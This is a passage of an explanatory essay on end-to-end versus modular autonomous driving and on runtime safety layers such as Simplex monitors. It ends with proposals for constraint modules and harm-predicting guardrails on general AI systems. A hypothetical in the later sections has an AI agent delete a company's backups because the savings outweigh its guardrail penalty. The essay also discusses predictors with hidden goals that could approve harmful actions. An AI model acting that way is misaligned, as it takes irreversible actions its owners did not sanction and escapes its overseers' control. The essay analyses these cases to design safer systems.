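The fourth argument is that an end-to-end system keeps improving as its developers add data and computing power. Elluswamy appeals to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that in AI research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task.

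An end-to-end driving model can learn from recorded drives that nobody has labeled, because each recording includes what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. A detector needs someone to draw boxes around the pedestrians in an image before it can learn from it. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's customers produce about 500 years of driving a day. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla uses triggers and small networks to pick out rare events, such as a fire engine crossing the road.

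Advocates also say that these systems cope well with new places. Elluswamy says that the first version Tesla released in China had learned from no Chinese data, yet it could back up along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve gave journalists rides in Tokyo four months after first driving there, in a vehicle that was also new to the company. Badrinarayanan argues that written rules become brittle in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers become more cautious.

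Elluswamy adds that when engineers correct a modular system one fault at a time, each repair can cause another fault. With a single large model, Tesla can train on all the difficult situations together. Retraining can also cause new faults, though, so the approach still needs a good way to find them before release.

Another advantage is that a network of fixed size takes about the same time for every decision, whereas an optimizer can occasionally take far too long, as the one in Torc's planner did. This is a drawback of optimizers that search for an answer more than of modules in general, since adding up votes for a fixed list of candidates also takes a predictable time.

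Elluswamy acknowledges that the amount of input makes learning harder. Thirty seconds of video from all the cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, which the network must turn into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. Many patterns in the input will happen to match what drivers did, and these can mislead the network. In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a personal blog, qwagrox gives an example. Drivers often brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, but the underlying reason may be a red light farther on. A network that has learned only to brake when it sees brake lights could brake hard when the driver ahead taps the pedal by mistake.

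More data helps only if it includes cases where the two explanations call for different actions. Kendall says that a driving system with unlimited data would be little more than a lookup table, but that nobody can collect that much. Kendall also says that Wayve can't just add data and hope errors disappear, and that the design itself has to be safe.

Driving in many cities shows that a system can adapt, but gives little information about how often it fails. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end models to be faster to develop and deploy. But in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Khastgir declines to call either approach safer.

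### A robot trained in parts and as a whole

In the best-known early experiment on joint training, Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a network with about 92,000 weights to turn camera images into forces on a robot arm's seven joints (*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, 2016). The robot had to hang a coat hanger on a rack, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle.

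The researchers compared three versions. In the first, the vision part estimated the position and orientation of the target object, and the control part acted on that estimate. In the second, the vision part learned the same task, but it passed on the 32 image points from which it made its estimate, and the researchers trained only the control part after that. The third version also passed on image points, but the researchers trained both parts together on the robot's task. These are the success rates for target positions that the robot had practiced:

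| Task | Trials | Object position, separate training | Image points, separate training | Image points, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 18 | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 27 | 0% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Toy hammer | 45 | 8.9% | 62.2% | 91.1% |

On the bottle cap, joint training raised the success rate with image points from 55.6% to 88.9%.

Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, object that the gain may reflect a poor initial split between the parts. Joint training can make up for a bad split, but a better split might have done so too. The results partly support this objection. On the cube task, replacing the object's position with image points raised the success rate from 0% to 70.4% without joint training. Distance is hard to judge accurately from a single camera, so a position in space was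 a poor interface for tasks that need precise movements.

Joint training then added another 26 percentage points with the interface unchanged. A third interface might have made that gain smaller, but the experiment included only two. The jointly trained network also had intermediate answers to learn from, since its vision part first learned to estimate object positions from labeled images and the training method used the target's true position. The experiment therefore supports training the parts first and then adjusting them together, which fits Glasmachers's finding that networks trained together from the start can fail to learn.

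### Readable modules trained together

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, a driving system that is trained jointly but keeps separate modules for tracking road users, mapping the road, forecasting movements, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning a path. Each module before the planner produces an output that people can read, and has its own training error for that output. The modules also pass each other lists of learned numbers, so the planner isn't limited to the information in the readable outputs.

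The researchers trained the tracking and mapping modules first, then all five modules together. During use, a final step moves the planned path away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. The prediction is a soft signal, because the step balances distance from those areas against staying close to the original path.

UniAD was tested on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. Its planned paths for the next three seconds were on average 1.03 meters from the human driver's, compared with 2.11 meters for ST-P3, an earlier camera-based system. UniAD's paths overlapped with another road user in 0.31% of cases, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3. However, ST-P3 was also an end-to-end system with readable intermediate outputs, so this comparison doesn't show what joint training adds.

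In a more informative comparison, the researchers built a version in which all the tasks shared the same image features but didn't pass information to one another. Its average distance from the human's path was 1.15 meters and its collision rate was 0.94%. Connecting the modules reduced these to 1.00 meters and 0.43%. Both versions were trained jointly, so the improvement came from letting the planner use what the other modules had learned. Testing joint training itself would require a version with the same connected modules trained separately, which neither comparison included. The tests also used recordings, in which the car's choices can't change what happens next.

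UniAD weakens the argument that a system must give up readable modules to avoid losing information. Engineers can read a map and a list of objects from its modules, which also send the planner learned numbers containing details that the map and list leave out. However, a correct map no longer guarantees that the planner received correct information, because the error could be in those numbers.

Newer designs have replaced both systems. VAD (2023) described roads and road users with lines and points instead of UniAD's dense grids, and ran 2.5 times as fast. For robot arms, models such as RT-2 (2023) started from networks already trained on images and text from the web, so a robot could follow written instructions about objects it had never handled. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the leading commercial approach to driving by 2026 was to train large networks on data from fleets of cars,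 first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Tesla moved to a single network with version 12 of its software in 2024, and Wayve began supervised rides for Uber customers in London (Wayve, 2026).

Some of the commercial systems have internal structure. Wayve's model produces a safety map and identifies safe paths, and Waymo trains its separate modules together. By 2026, the choice is therefore more often how much structure to put inside a jointly trained network than whether to use modules at all.

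### Looking inside the black box

The most common objection to end-to-end models is that nobody can tell why they make a given decision. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van, but its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Kendall replies that tools for studying networks have improved a lot, and that it is naive to expect to trace an intelligent machine's decision to a single line of code. Elluswamy responds by pointing to additional outputs, written reasoning and simulation.

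The network that drives a Tesla can also output the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights, the edges of the road and a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the car parks too close to another car, engineers can check whether the network got that car's shape wrong. Tesla can include these outputs during training, to help the network learn the right connections, and remove them when the car is driving.

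An end-to-end driving network can have an additional output that reports pedestrians. If its reports are correct, the network's internal representation of the scene contains that information, but the steering may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, engineers have to change the part of the representation that the pedestrian output uses and see whether the steering changes.

A display for passengers is even weaker evidence. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 of Tesla's software, which reached its first users in November 2026, shows a live reconstruction of the street and the car's planned path. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* that a model with a billion parameters generates this view as video. A realistic video can contain mistakes that a passenger wouldn't notice, and it doesn't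 explain why the car chose its path.

Written reasoning comes closer to an explanation. In one of Tesla's examples, the model describes a road blocked by cones, states that it can't continue straight, and changes its route. If the car had driven into the cones, engineers could check whether the model had recognized the closure. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) reports on another system that explains a car's decisions in real time.

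Elluswamy says that such checks allow Tesla to make guarantees about rare situations. They can reveal errors, but a sensible explanation in one case doesn't guarantee a sensible action in the next. The action may also not follow from the explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, needed extra training to make its path agree with its reasoning. That training improved a measure of their consistency by 37%. Tesla's network also has little time to write out its reasoning because it sends a command 36 times a second, so Elluswamy expects it to reason at length only when a situation requires it.

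To test its driving network, Tesla built a second network that simulates the world. Given the recent video and the car's action, it generates what all eight cameras would show next. The driving network then responds with another action, and the cycle repeats, which makes this a closed-loop test, unlike UniAD's. Engineers can replay an old failure, such as a car that passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and check that the new version keeps a larger distance. They can also alter a recording so that a car in the next lane cuts in.

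With enough computing power, engineers can test a far larger number of dangerous situations in simulation than they could stage on a road. If the car gets through a million randomly chosen simulations without a collision, they can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about three in a million. But that figure applies to real roads only as far as the simulator reproduces them. In the replay with the dog walker, the simulator left out a stop sign. Elluswamy said this didn't matter, which is reasonable for a test of how far the car stays from pedestrians. But the same replay would be useless for testing whether the car stops at the sign.

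Elluswamy also argues that Tesla can check the simulator and the driving network independently, because it trains them differently and gives the simulator information that the driving network lacks. But both learn from the same fleet's recordings. If those recordings don't include a certain kind of accident, the driving network may not have learned to avoid it, and the simulator may never generate it.

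## The case for a learned planner with a separate safety layer

Supporters of a mixed design let a learned model drive but put a separately built safety layer between it and the vehicle's controls, because no amount of simulation can prove that an end-to-end model will never steer into oncoming traffic. The layer accepts each proposed action, corrects it, or replaces it with a fallback. The model can then respond to puddles and geese in ways that nobody could write as rules, while the layer enforces explicit limits set by engineers.

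### A simple program that guards a complex one

The idea is older than learned driving. Sha (2001) called it "using simplicity to control complexity", and the Simplex architecture applies it. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes this architecture as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to get the abilities of the first and the safety of the second.

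Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow program, Bubble Sort, that they have proved always works, and a fast program that is too complicated to verify. They can run the fast one and check that its output is in order. If it isn't, or if the program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct no matter how many bugs the fast program has.

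This helps because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. For 10,000 items, the check takes 9,999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort can take about 50 million.

The check must also require that the fast program only rearrange items, without adding, changing or deleting any. Otherwise, the program could return "1, 2, 3" for every input and pass. A safety layer for a car has a similar gap if it checks only for collisions, because a planner that keeps the car parked would always pass.

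A steering command is harder to check than a list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the correct one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can handle, which is easier to determine. It rejects any command that might not and allows the rest, even if a better command existed.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. To benefit from both, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize, even while the normal controller is in control.

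The unverified part can also be a person. Sha also mentions a pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump still has to be safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) likewise allows the unverified controller to be a human pilot. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

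Simplex began as a way to update industrial software without shutting down the plant. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) point out that the usual protection, a majority vote among several computers, works badly for updates. If engineers install the new version on one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so even a large improvement has no effect. If they install it on two and it has a bug, the system fails. Simplex first runs the new version alongside the old one and monitors its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the new version takes over, but it keeps control only while the equipment stays within safe limits. To demonstrate this, the researchers let audience members rewrite the program that balanced an upright pendulum and add any bugs they liked, and the changes could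 improve the balancing but not make it worse.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor has to switch to the fallback before anything has gone wrong. A car traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle needs 50 meters to stop if its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s². If the monitor switches only when the car is 10 meters away, stopping would take 20 m/s² of braking, about twice what a road car can manage.

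Engineers therefore work out the set of *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, use this set as the boundary for switching. In the car example, with a gap g to the obstacle, a speed v and fallback braking b, a state is recoverable if

h = g − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

Here h is the distance the car would have left over after stopping. Switching when h reaches zero is slightly too late, because the monitor only checks at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin λ, the most that h could fall before the next check. The fallback takes over when h < λ.

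If the monitor checks ten times a second and the learned planner can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car could cover 2.0 meters between checks and reach 20.2 m/s. Its stopping distance would then be 51.0 meters. So λ is about 3 meters, and the fallback must take over when the gap is below 53 meters.

In the original design, the fallback then stays in control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That may be acceptable for a faulty software update, but a car that drove on its fallback for the rest of the trip after one bad proposal would be of little use. Mehmood and colleagues return control to the learned planner once h is greater than m·λ, where m is a whole number above 1. With m = 5 and a speed of 20 m/s, the planner regains control only if the car has about 15 meters to spare, and it then keeps control for at least about half a second.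 Using two different thresholds prevents the rapid alternation that Redgrave and colleagues call dithering.

The recoverable set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², a monitor whose model uses 4 m/s² would still switch at 53 meters, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 14 m/s. For such cases, RSimplex adds a separate monitor that estimates how far the system's actual movement departs from the model, and the fallback also takes over if the difference gets too large. The fallback is designed to tolerate such differences up to a known size. Wang and colleagues still assume that the sensors work.

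Crenshaw used Simplex to make sensing more reliable in a laboratory where model cars kept colliding because an overhead vision system misjudged their positions. The new version reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so a car could stop when its position was too uncertain.

Verifying a fallback controller in advance is a lot of work, and some of the best controllers are too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, so neither the main controller nor the fallback needs its own proof. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, the checks have to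 finish in time, which is difficult on a small onboard computer.

### Three driving systems

At a driving conference in September 2026, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said the mainstream approach in development combines rules for safety with end-to-end AI for judgment, according to a Japanese report on the event (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). Three companies have published outlines of such systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). General Motors describes its version in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), and NVIDIA describes its own on the product page for its DRIVE AV software.

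| | What the safety layer checks | What does the checking | Not explained in these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Every proposed trajectory, for collision risk and against physical limits and traffic law | A separate AI-based system on the car | What replaces a rejected trajectory, and how often that happens |
| NVIDIA | Two trajectories, one from a classical system and one from an end-to-end model | An arbitration layer | How it compares them, and what happens if both are unsafe |
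| GM | Proposed trajectories, against physics, drivable space and safety margins | Guardrails based on explicit calculations | Whether the guardrails reject, adjust or replace a trajectory |

Two parts of Waymo's main model take in sensor data. One combines data from cameras, laser scanners and radar for fast reactions. The other is a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. A third part uses the information from both to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and propose trajectories.

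Waymo trains the parts of its model end to end, and they pass learned representations to each other. The model also outputs readable descriptions of objects and road layouts, which Waymo uses to check trajectories while the car is driving, run simulations and score the car's driving.

Waymo calls the validation layer a "hard backstop" and won't operate at scale without one. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety standard. Waymo gave no figures to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with its head start.

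Sha's monitor is simple enough to verify, whereas Waymo's safety layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. These methods may help it catch dangers that a short program would miss, but a proof about a simple monitor doesn't apply to it. The main model also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the planner and the checker may not be entirely separate.

NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side. One is a classical perception and planning system with a safety certification. The other is built around Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, meaning a network that takes in images and text and outputs actions. According to the conference report, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said each system produces a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one in real time. The largest version of Alpamayo has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA shrinks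 it to about 2 billion to run in a car.

With this design, the car always has a second trajectory ready, but that trajectory may not be safe. The arbitration layer could accept the learned trajectory several times in a row because each short stretch looks safe, and the car could still end up in a position from which the classical planner can't recover. Simplex avoids this by accepting a command only if the fallback can still recover afterward. None of the public descriptions cited here mentions such a condition.

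Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's driving software, said in a demonstration that the car takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned planner's. Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports this without explaining how safety and comfort are combined. A weighted sum of the two could favor a somewhat riskier path because it is more comfortable, which a ranking that puts safety first would rule out. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that the European robotaxis, vans and trucks planned on NVIDIA's platform were not yet in full commercial service in October 2026.

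In GM's design, the planner receives learned numbers from the sensors and the readable objects and maps that the perception part produces. The guardrails can use the same objects and maps. During training, these also help score the planner's behavior, for example through penalties for collisions and crossed road boundaries. Agarwal presents this as a way to handle 99% of everyday driving and leaves the rarest situations to further research. A safety layer matters most in those situations, but Agarwal gives no test results for the guardrails.

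### What a blend gives up

A designer can also mix the learned command with a safer one instead of checking it. Tatari tested this for steering in August 2026, in a simulated car moving at a constant 15 m/s. The safer command came from model predictive control (MPC), which at each step predicts the car's movement over the next 0.75 seconds, finds the best series of steering angles within set limits, and carries out only the first. Tatari trained the learned controller by trial and error on the same simulated car, running the training five times from different random starting points to make sure a good result wasn't luck.

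The final steering angle was

δ = (1 − α)·δ_MPC + α·δ_learned

with α at about 0.92, clipped to the car's steering limit of 0.4 radians. Tatari compared the blend with each of its parts and with a simple feedback controller. The first column below is for a car that starts 20 centimeters off its path and slightly misaligned. The second covers 25 starting positions for each of the five trained versions, and counts a run as failed if the car strayed more than a meter from the path.

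| Controller | Typical error (root mean square) | Failed runs out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedback | 3.2 cm | 0 |
| MPC | 2.8 cm | 0 |
| Learned | 1.7 cm | 3 |
| Blend | 1.7 cm | 3 |

The blend was as accurate as the learned controller and failed in the same three runs. In all three, the car started at the maximum distance from the path and the maximum misalignment allowed in the training examples, and the learned controller steered fully in the wrong direction. MPC's share of the command can't exceed 0.03 radians, so even if MPC steered fully the other way, the combined command would still be about 0.34 radians in the wrong direction.

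The way Tatari chose α partly explains this. The tuning score measured tracking error and steering effort from a single ordinary starting position and did not penalize failed runs, so it favored the learned controller. An equal mixture had a typical error of 2.0 centimeters, which keeps more than two-thirds of the improvement over MPC.

Tatari suggests lowering α whenever the car leaves the conditions it trained for, but hasn't tested this. It would also require detecting in time that the car had left those conditions. If the learned planner and MPC have equal shares, a full left turn from one cancels a full right turn from the other, so α would have to fall below one-half before MPC could steer the car back.

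The alternative, called a predictive safety filter, solves the constrained problem again. The optimizer looks for a plan that satisfies every limit and starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command. The blend saves little computation compared with this filter, because it already has to solve MPC's own problem at every step.

The blend loses most of the guarantees. For example, MPC's plan never changes the steering angle by more than 0.15 radians per step, but the blended angle can jump by about 0.74 radians in one step if the learned command flips from full left to full right. The blend also doesn't guarantee that the car stays in a safe set of states, or that MPC will still have a solution at the next step. A filter would provide those two guarantees only if its plans also had to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, and Tatari is working on such a version.

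### A safety layer on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) rejected blending controllers for their robot because it is hard to certify. Two controllers that each work alone can cancel each other out when mixed, or make the robot settle somewhere neither would have taken it. They also had doubts about filters that correct each command, such as control barrier functions. Near the edge of the safe set, a filter can switch on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors.

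They chose Simplex instead. Their wheeled robot follows a path outdoors, as a parcel-delivery robot might. The learned controller imitates recorded examples of driving, and the fallback is a standard path-following method. Before the robot goes into use, a program calculates the positions and headings from which the fallback can bring it back to its path, for each of many combinations of conditions. While the robot is driving, the monitor looks up the results for the current conditions, which takes far less time than recalculating them.

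The team tested the system in two simulators and then on the physical robot. The robot stayed within its safe limits even when they deliberately introduced faults, and the safety layer also protected it from the learned controller's mistakes. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time available.

This kind of safety layer doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it could in principle work with a vision-language-action model too. But in this experiment, "safe" only meant staying close enough to the path and facing roughly the right way. A robot arm that hands someone a knife can follow its planned path perfectly and still cut them. A safety layer for that arm would also need modules that detect the person's hand and the blade, and rules for how the blade may approach the hand.

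### Needless interventions

A safety layer can make driving worse by intervening when nothing is wrong. If it checks ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it will intervene needlessly about once every three hours of driving. When the fallback is hard braking, each needless intervention puts the car behind at risk.

Some of these interventions happen because the fallback is weak. In the earlier example, the fallback braked at 4 m/s² and took over at 53 meters. If it could brake at only 2 m/s², it would have to take over at 104 meters, even though the learned planner might have been about to stop smoothly on its own. Mehmood and colleagues therefore design their fallback only to reach safer states as fast as possible, which leaves the learned controller in charge more of the time. Jäger and colleagues allow switching between several fallbacks, so a state counts as recoverable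 if any one of them can handle it.

The monitor can also switch too early because engineers often can't compute the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove is safe. Better mathematics helps it switch later. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports conditions that, in tests on a simulated local power grid, triggered the switch only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

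The learned controller can also improve. Phan and colleagues use each intervention by the safety layer as a training example, so the controller learns to avoid the proposals that triggered the fallback. This works only if the intervention was justified. If the safety layer mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, retraining will teach the controller to brake for plastic bags.

### A planner that is still hard to inspect

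GM's Agarwal accepts that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer, but argues that engineers still can't easily see how the model makes decisions, test its parts or train it with less data. GM therefore adds the readable objects and maps, which help engineers trace errors. But as in UniAD, the planner also receives learned numbers that people can't interpret.

Sha would reply that safety doesn't depend on understanding the planner. The proof covers the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and it holds for any planner, including a person. All three must keep working when the planner fails, so Sha requires that faults in the planner can't corrupt them or use up the computing time they need.

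That reply is right for the limits the layer enforces. It doesn't help with behavior that breaks no limit, such as waiting at a junction until the drivers behind lose patience, or passing a nervous cyclist with the minimum legal gap. In these cases the quality of the driving depends entirely on the learned planner, and engineers who want to improve it still need to find out why it acted as it did.

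## Proposals for general AI systems with separate constraint modules

A car's safety layer can work with distances and speeds, but nobody has a formula for how close a general-purpose AI system's answer comes to helping someone make a poison. Separate constraints for such systems therefore need another signal, such as a learned cost or a predicted probability of harm. By late 2026, researchers had done the most testing on Safe RLHF, which applies the constraint only while a language model is training. Designs that keep a separate module in place while the system is running were still mostly proposals.

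### Searching for the plan with the lowest cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposes one of these designs. In slides, LeCun (2023) lists its main modules: a perception module that estimates the current state of the world, a world model that predicts future states, a cost module that computes "discomfort", and an actor that looks for the best sequence of actions.

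Let sₜ be the state at step t, aₜ the action, W the world model and c the cost. The system rates a plan like this:

sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)  and  C(plan) = Σₜ c(sₜ₊₁)

The actor adjusts the actions to lower C, carries out the start of the plan with the lowest C it finds, and plans again from the new state. The MPC controller in Tatari's steering test works the same way, but it uses equations for how a car moves, whereas LeCun's world model has to learn from data how the world behaves.

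Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost module has two parts. Engineers write the first part, the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. It covers immediate problems such as damage to the system or a violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", so this part contains the guardrails. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, which lets the system avoid trouble that would occur after its plan ends.

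Suppose such a system has to reduce a company's data-storage bill. Deleting duplicate files would leave a bill of 40 and violate nothing. Deleting all the backups would leave a bill of 10 but add a guardrail penalty of 25. The totals are 40 and 35, so the system deletes the backups. Training can't weaken the guardrail, but large enough savings can still outweigh it. To make it a hard limit, engineers would have to make the actor discard every plan that violates it.

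The modules can still train together, because the gradient of the cost passes back through them as it does in an end-to-end driving model. The intrinsic cost passes this gradient back without changing itself. The actor can use the gradient to improve a plan, and training can use it to improve the actor. The world model needs different treatment. If it learned from the cost, it could lower the cost simply by predicting pleasant outcomes, so it has to learn from the difference between its predictions and what actually happens. (An actor that searches hard enough may also find plans for which the critic's estimate is wrong.)

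Searching for a plan takes time, so the 2022 paper also proposes training a faster network to imitate the results of planning. When that network acts directly, the system no longer compares the costs of different plans, and the guardrail affects its behavior only through what the network learned earlier.

Meta built part of this design in 2025. It trained its world model, V-JEPA 2, on video and on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, then used it to plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects. Possible actions were scored only by how close the predicted scene was to a picture of the goal, so the experiment tested the planning but not any guardrails.

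LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the effort has $1.03 billion in funding and that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found current models still brittle. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. The case for a separate cost module doesn't depend on that view, since a language model could also predict the outcomes of plans.

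### A predictor that estimates harm

LeCun's cost module is part of the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a constraint module, called Scientist AI, that engineers could attach to an agent built by someone else. Scientist AI estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

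The guardrail first considers what a safety rule might mean. Suppose the rule is "don't delete data that anyone needs", the threshold is 1%, and an agent wants to delete some old files:

| Meaning of "needs" | Plausibility | Chance that the deletion breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uses now | 60% | 0.2% |
| Has to keep by law | 30% | 0.5% |
| May want later | 10% | 4% |

Scientist AI estimates the chance that the deletion breaks the rule under *at least one* plausible meaning. That chance is at least 4%, so the system blocks the deletion, although the weighted average of 0.67% would pass. Bengio and colleagues also want a stricter threshold when the estimate itself is uncertain.

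In a 2026 version of the design, the guardrail compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the rule in log-odds, where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If H is the harmful event, the system withholds the output when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to build Scientist AI, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the system queries the predictor about the consequences of releasing it, and the predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm.

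LawZero doesn't give a risk for withholding the answer, so suppose it is 1%. The log-odds are −0.85 with the answer and −4.60 without it, a difference of 3.75. If α is 0.1, the system withholds the answer.

With α at 0.1, a single answer can raise the odds of harm by at most about 10.5%, but small increases can accumulate. If the risk starts at 0.1% and each of 50 answers adds 0.09 to the log-odds, every answer passes and the risk rises to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for all the answers together. But the rule for single answers doesn't enforce that limit, and their safety argument has to assume that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within it.

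### Why the predictor should have no goals

A guardrail with its own goals could approve harmful actions that served those goals. To prevent this, LawZero wants to train the predictor differently from a language model. Most text in the training data is recorded as a claim that someone made, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It can then learn that people often write about wanting to survive or deceive, without itself learning to imitate those people.

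The training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Otherwise, a predictor rewarded for accuracy might learn to forecast a bank run because the forecast could cause one. The predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its answers, as the guardrail requires. This restriction on rewards rules out joint training in which a gradient from an agent's results adjusts every module.

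Bengio and colleagues also argue in their 2025 paper that hidden goals would make an explanation of the data longer. Their method favors short explanations by halving an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of length. Ten extra bits of instructions for a hidden agent would therefore make an explanation 1,024 times less likely before the predictor uses any data.

The 2026 paper turns these ideas into a bound:

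P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

The predictor's weights are random at the start of training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured either.

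They expect R to be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk many times in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan needed 20 underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, as does Mobileye's argument about redundant detectors. But a single wrong belief, for example that anything a certain laboratory orders is harmless, could cause all 20 errors.

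Even if the bound holds, it covers only the risk that the predictor behaves as if it had hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by missing data. They also assume that withholding an output is the cautious choice. That usually makes sense for a question about toxins, but an AI system halfway through restarting a power grid can't safely stop, so it would need a fallback.

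LawZero hasn't built the whole system yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. As of November 2026, LawZero's listed research includes a test of whether language models notice changes to their internal activity, but no test of a Scientist AI guardrail.

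LawZero announced in July 2026 that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to it (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products are due in 2027. The 2025 paper suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails in the meantime, although those models have learned to imitate people, which the full design tries to avoid.

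### People choose among the plans

In the open agency model, which the researcher Eric Drexler put forward in 2023, the central decision module is a person or group. Some AI systems propose plans, others assess them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out. Drexler contrasts this with an "opaque, unitary" agent that does all these jobs internally.

In the storage example, one system might propose deleting the backups and another might propose moving old files to cheaper storage. An assessor reports that the company couldn't undo the deletion. The manager chooses the second plan, and the system that carries it out gets permission to move files but not to delete them. The assessor's report is a soft signal because the manager can ignore it, while the missing permission is a hard limit if the storage software enforces it.

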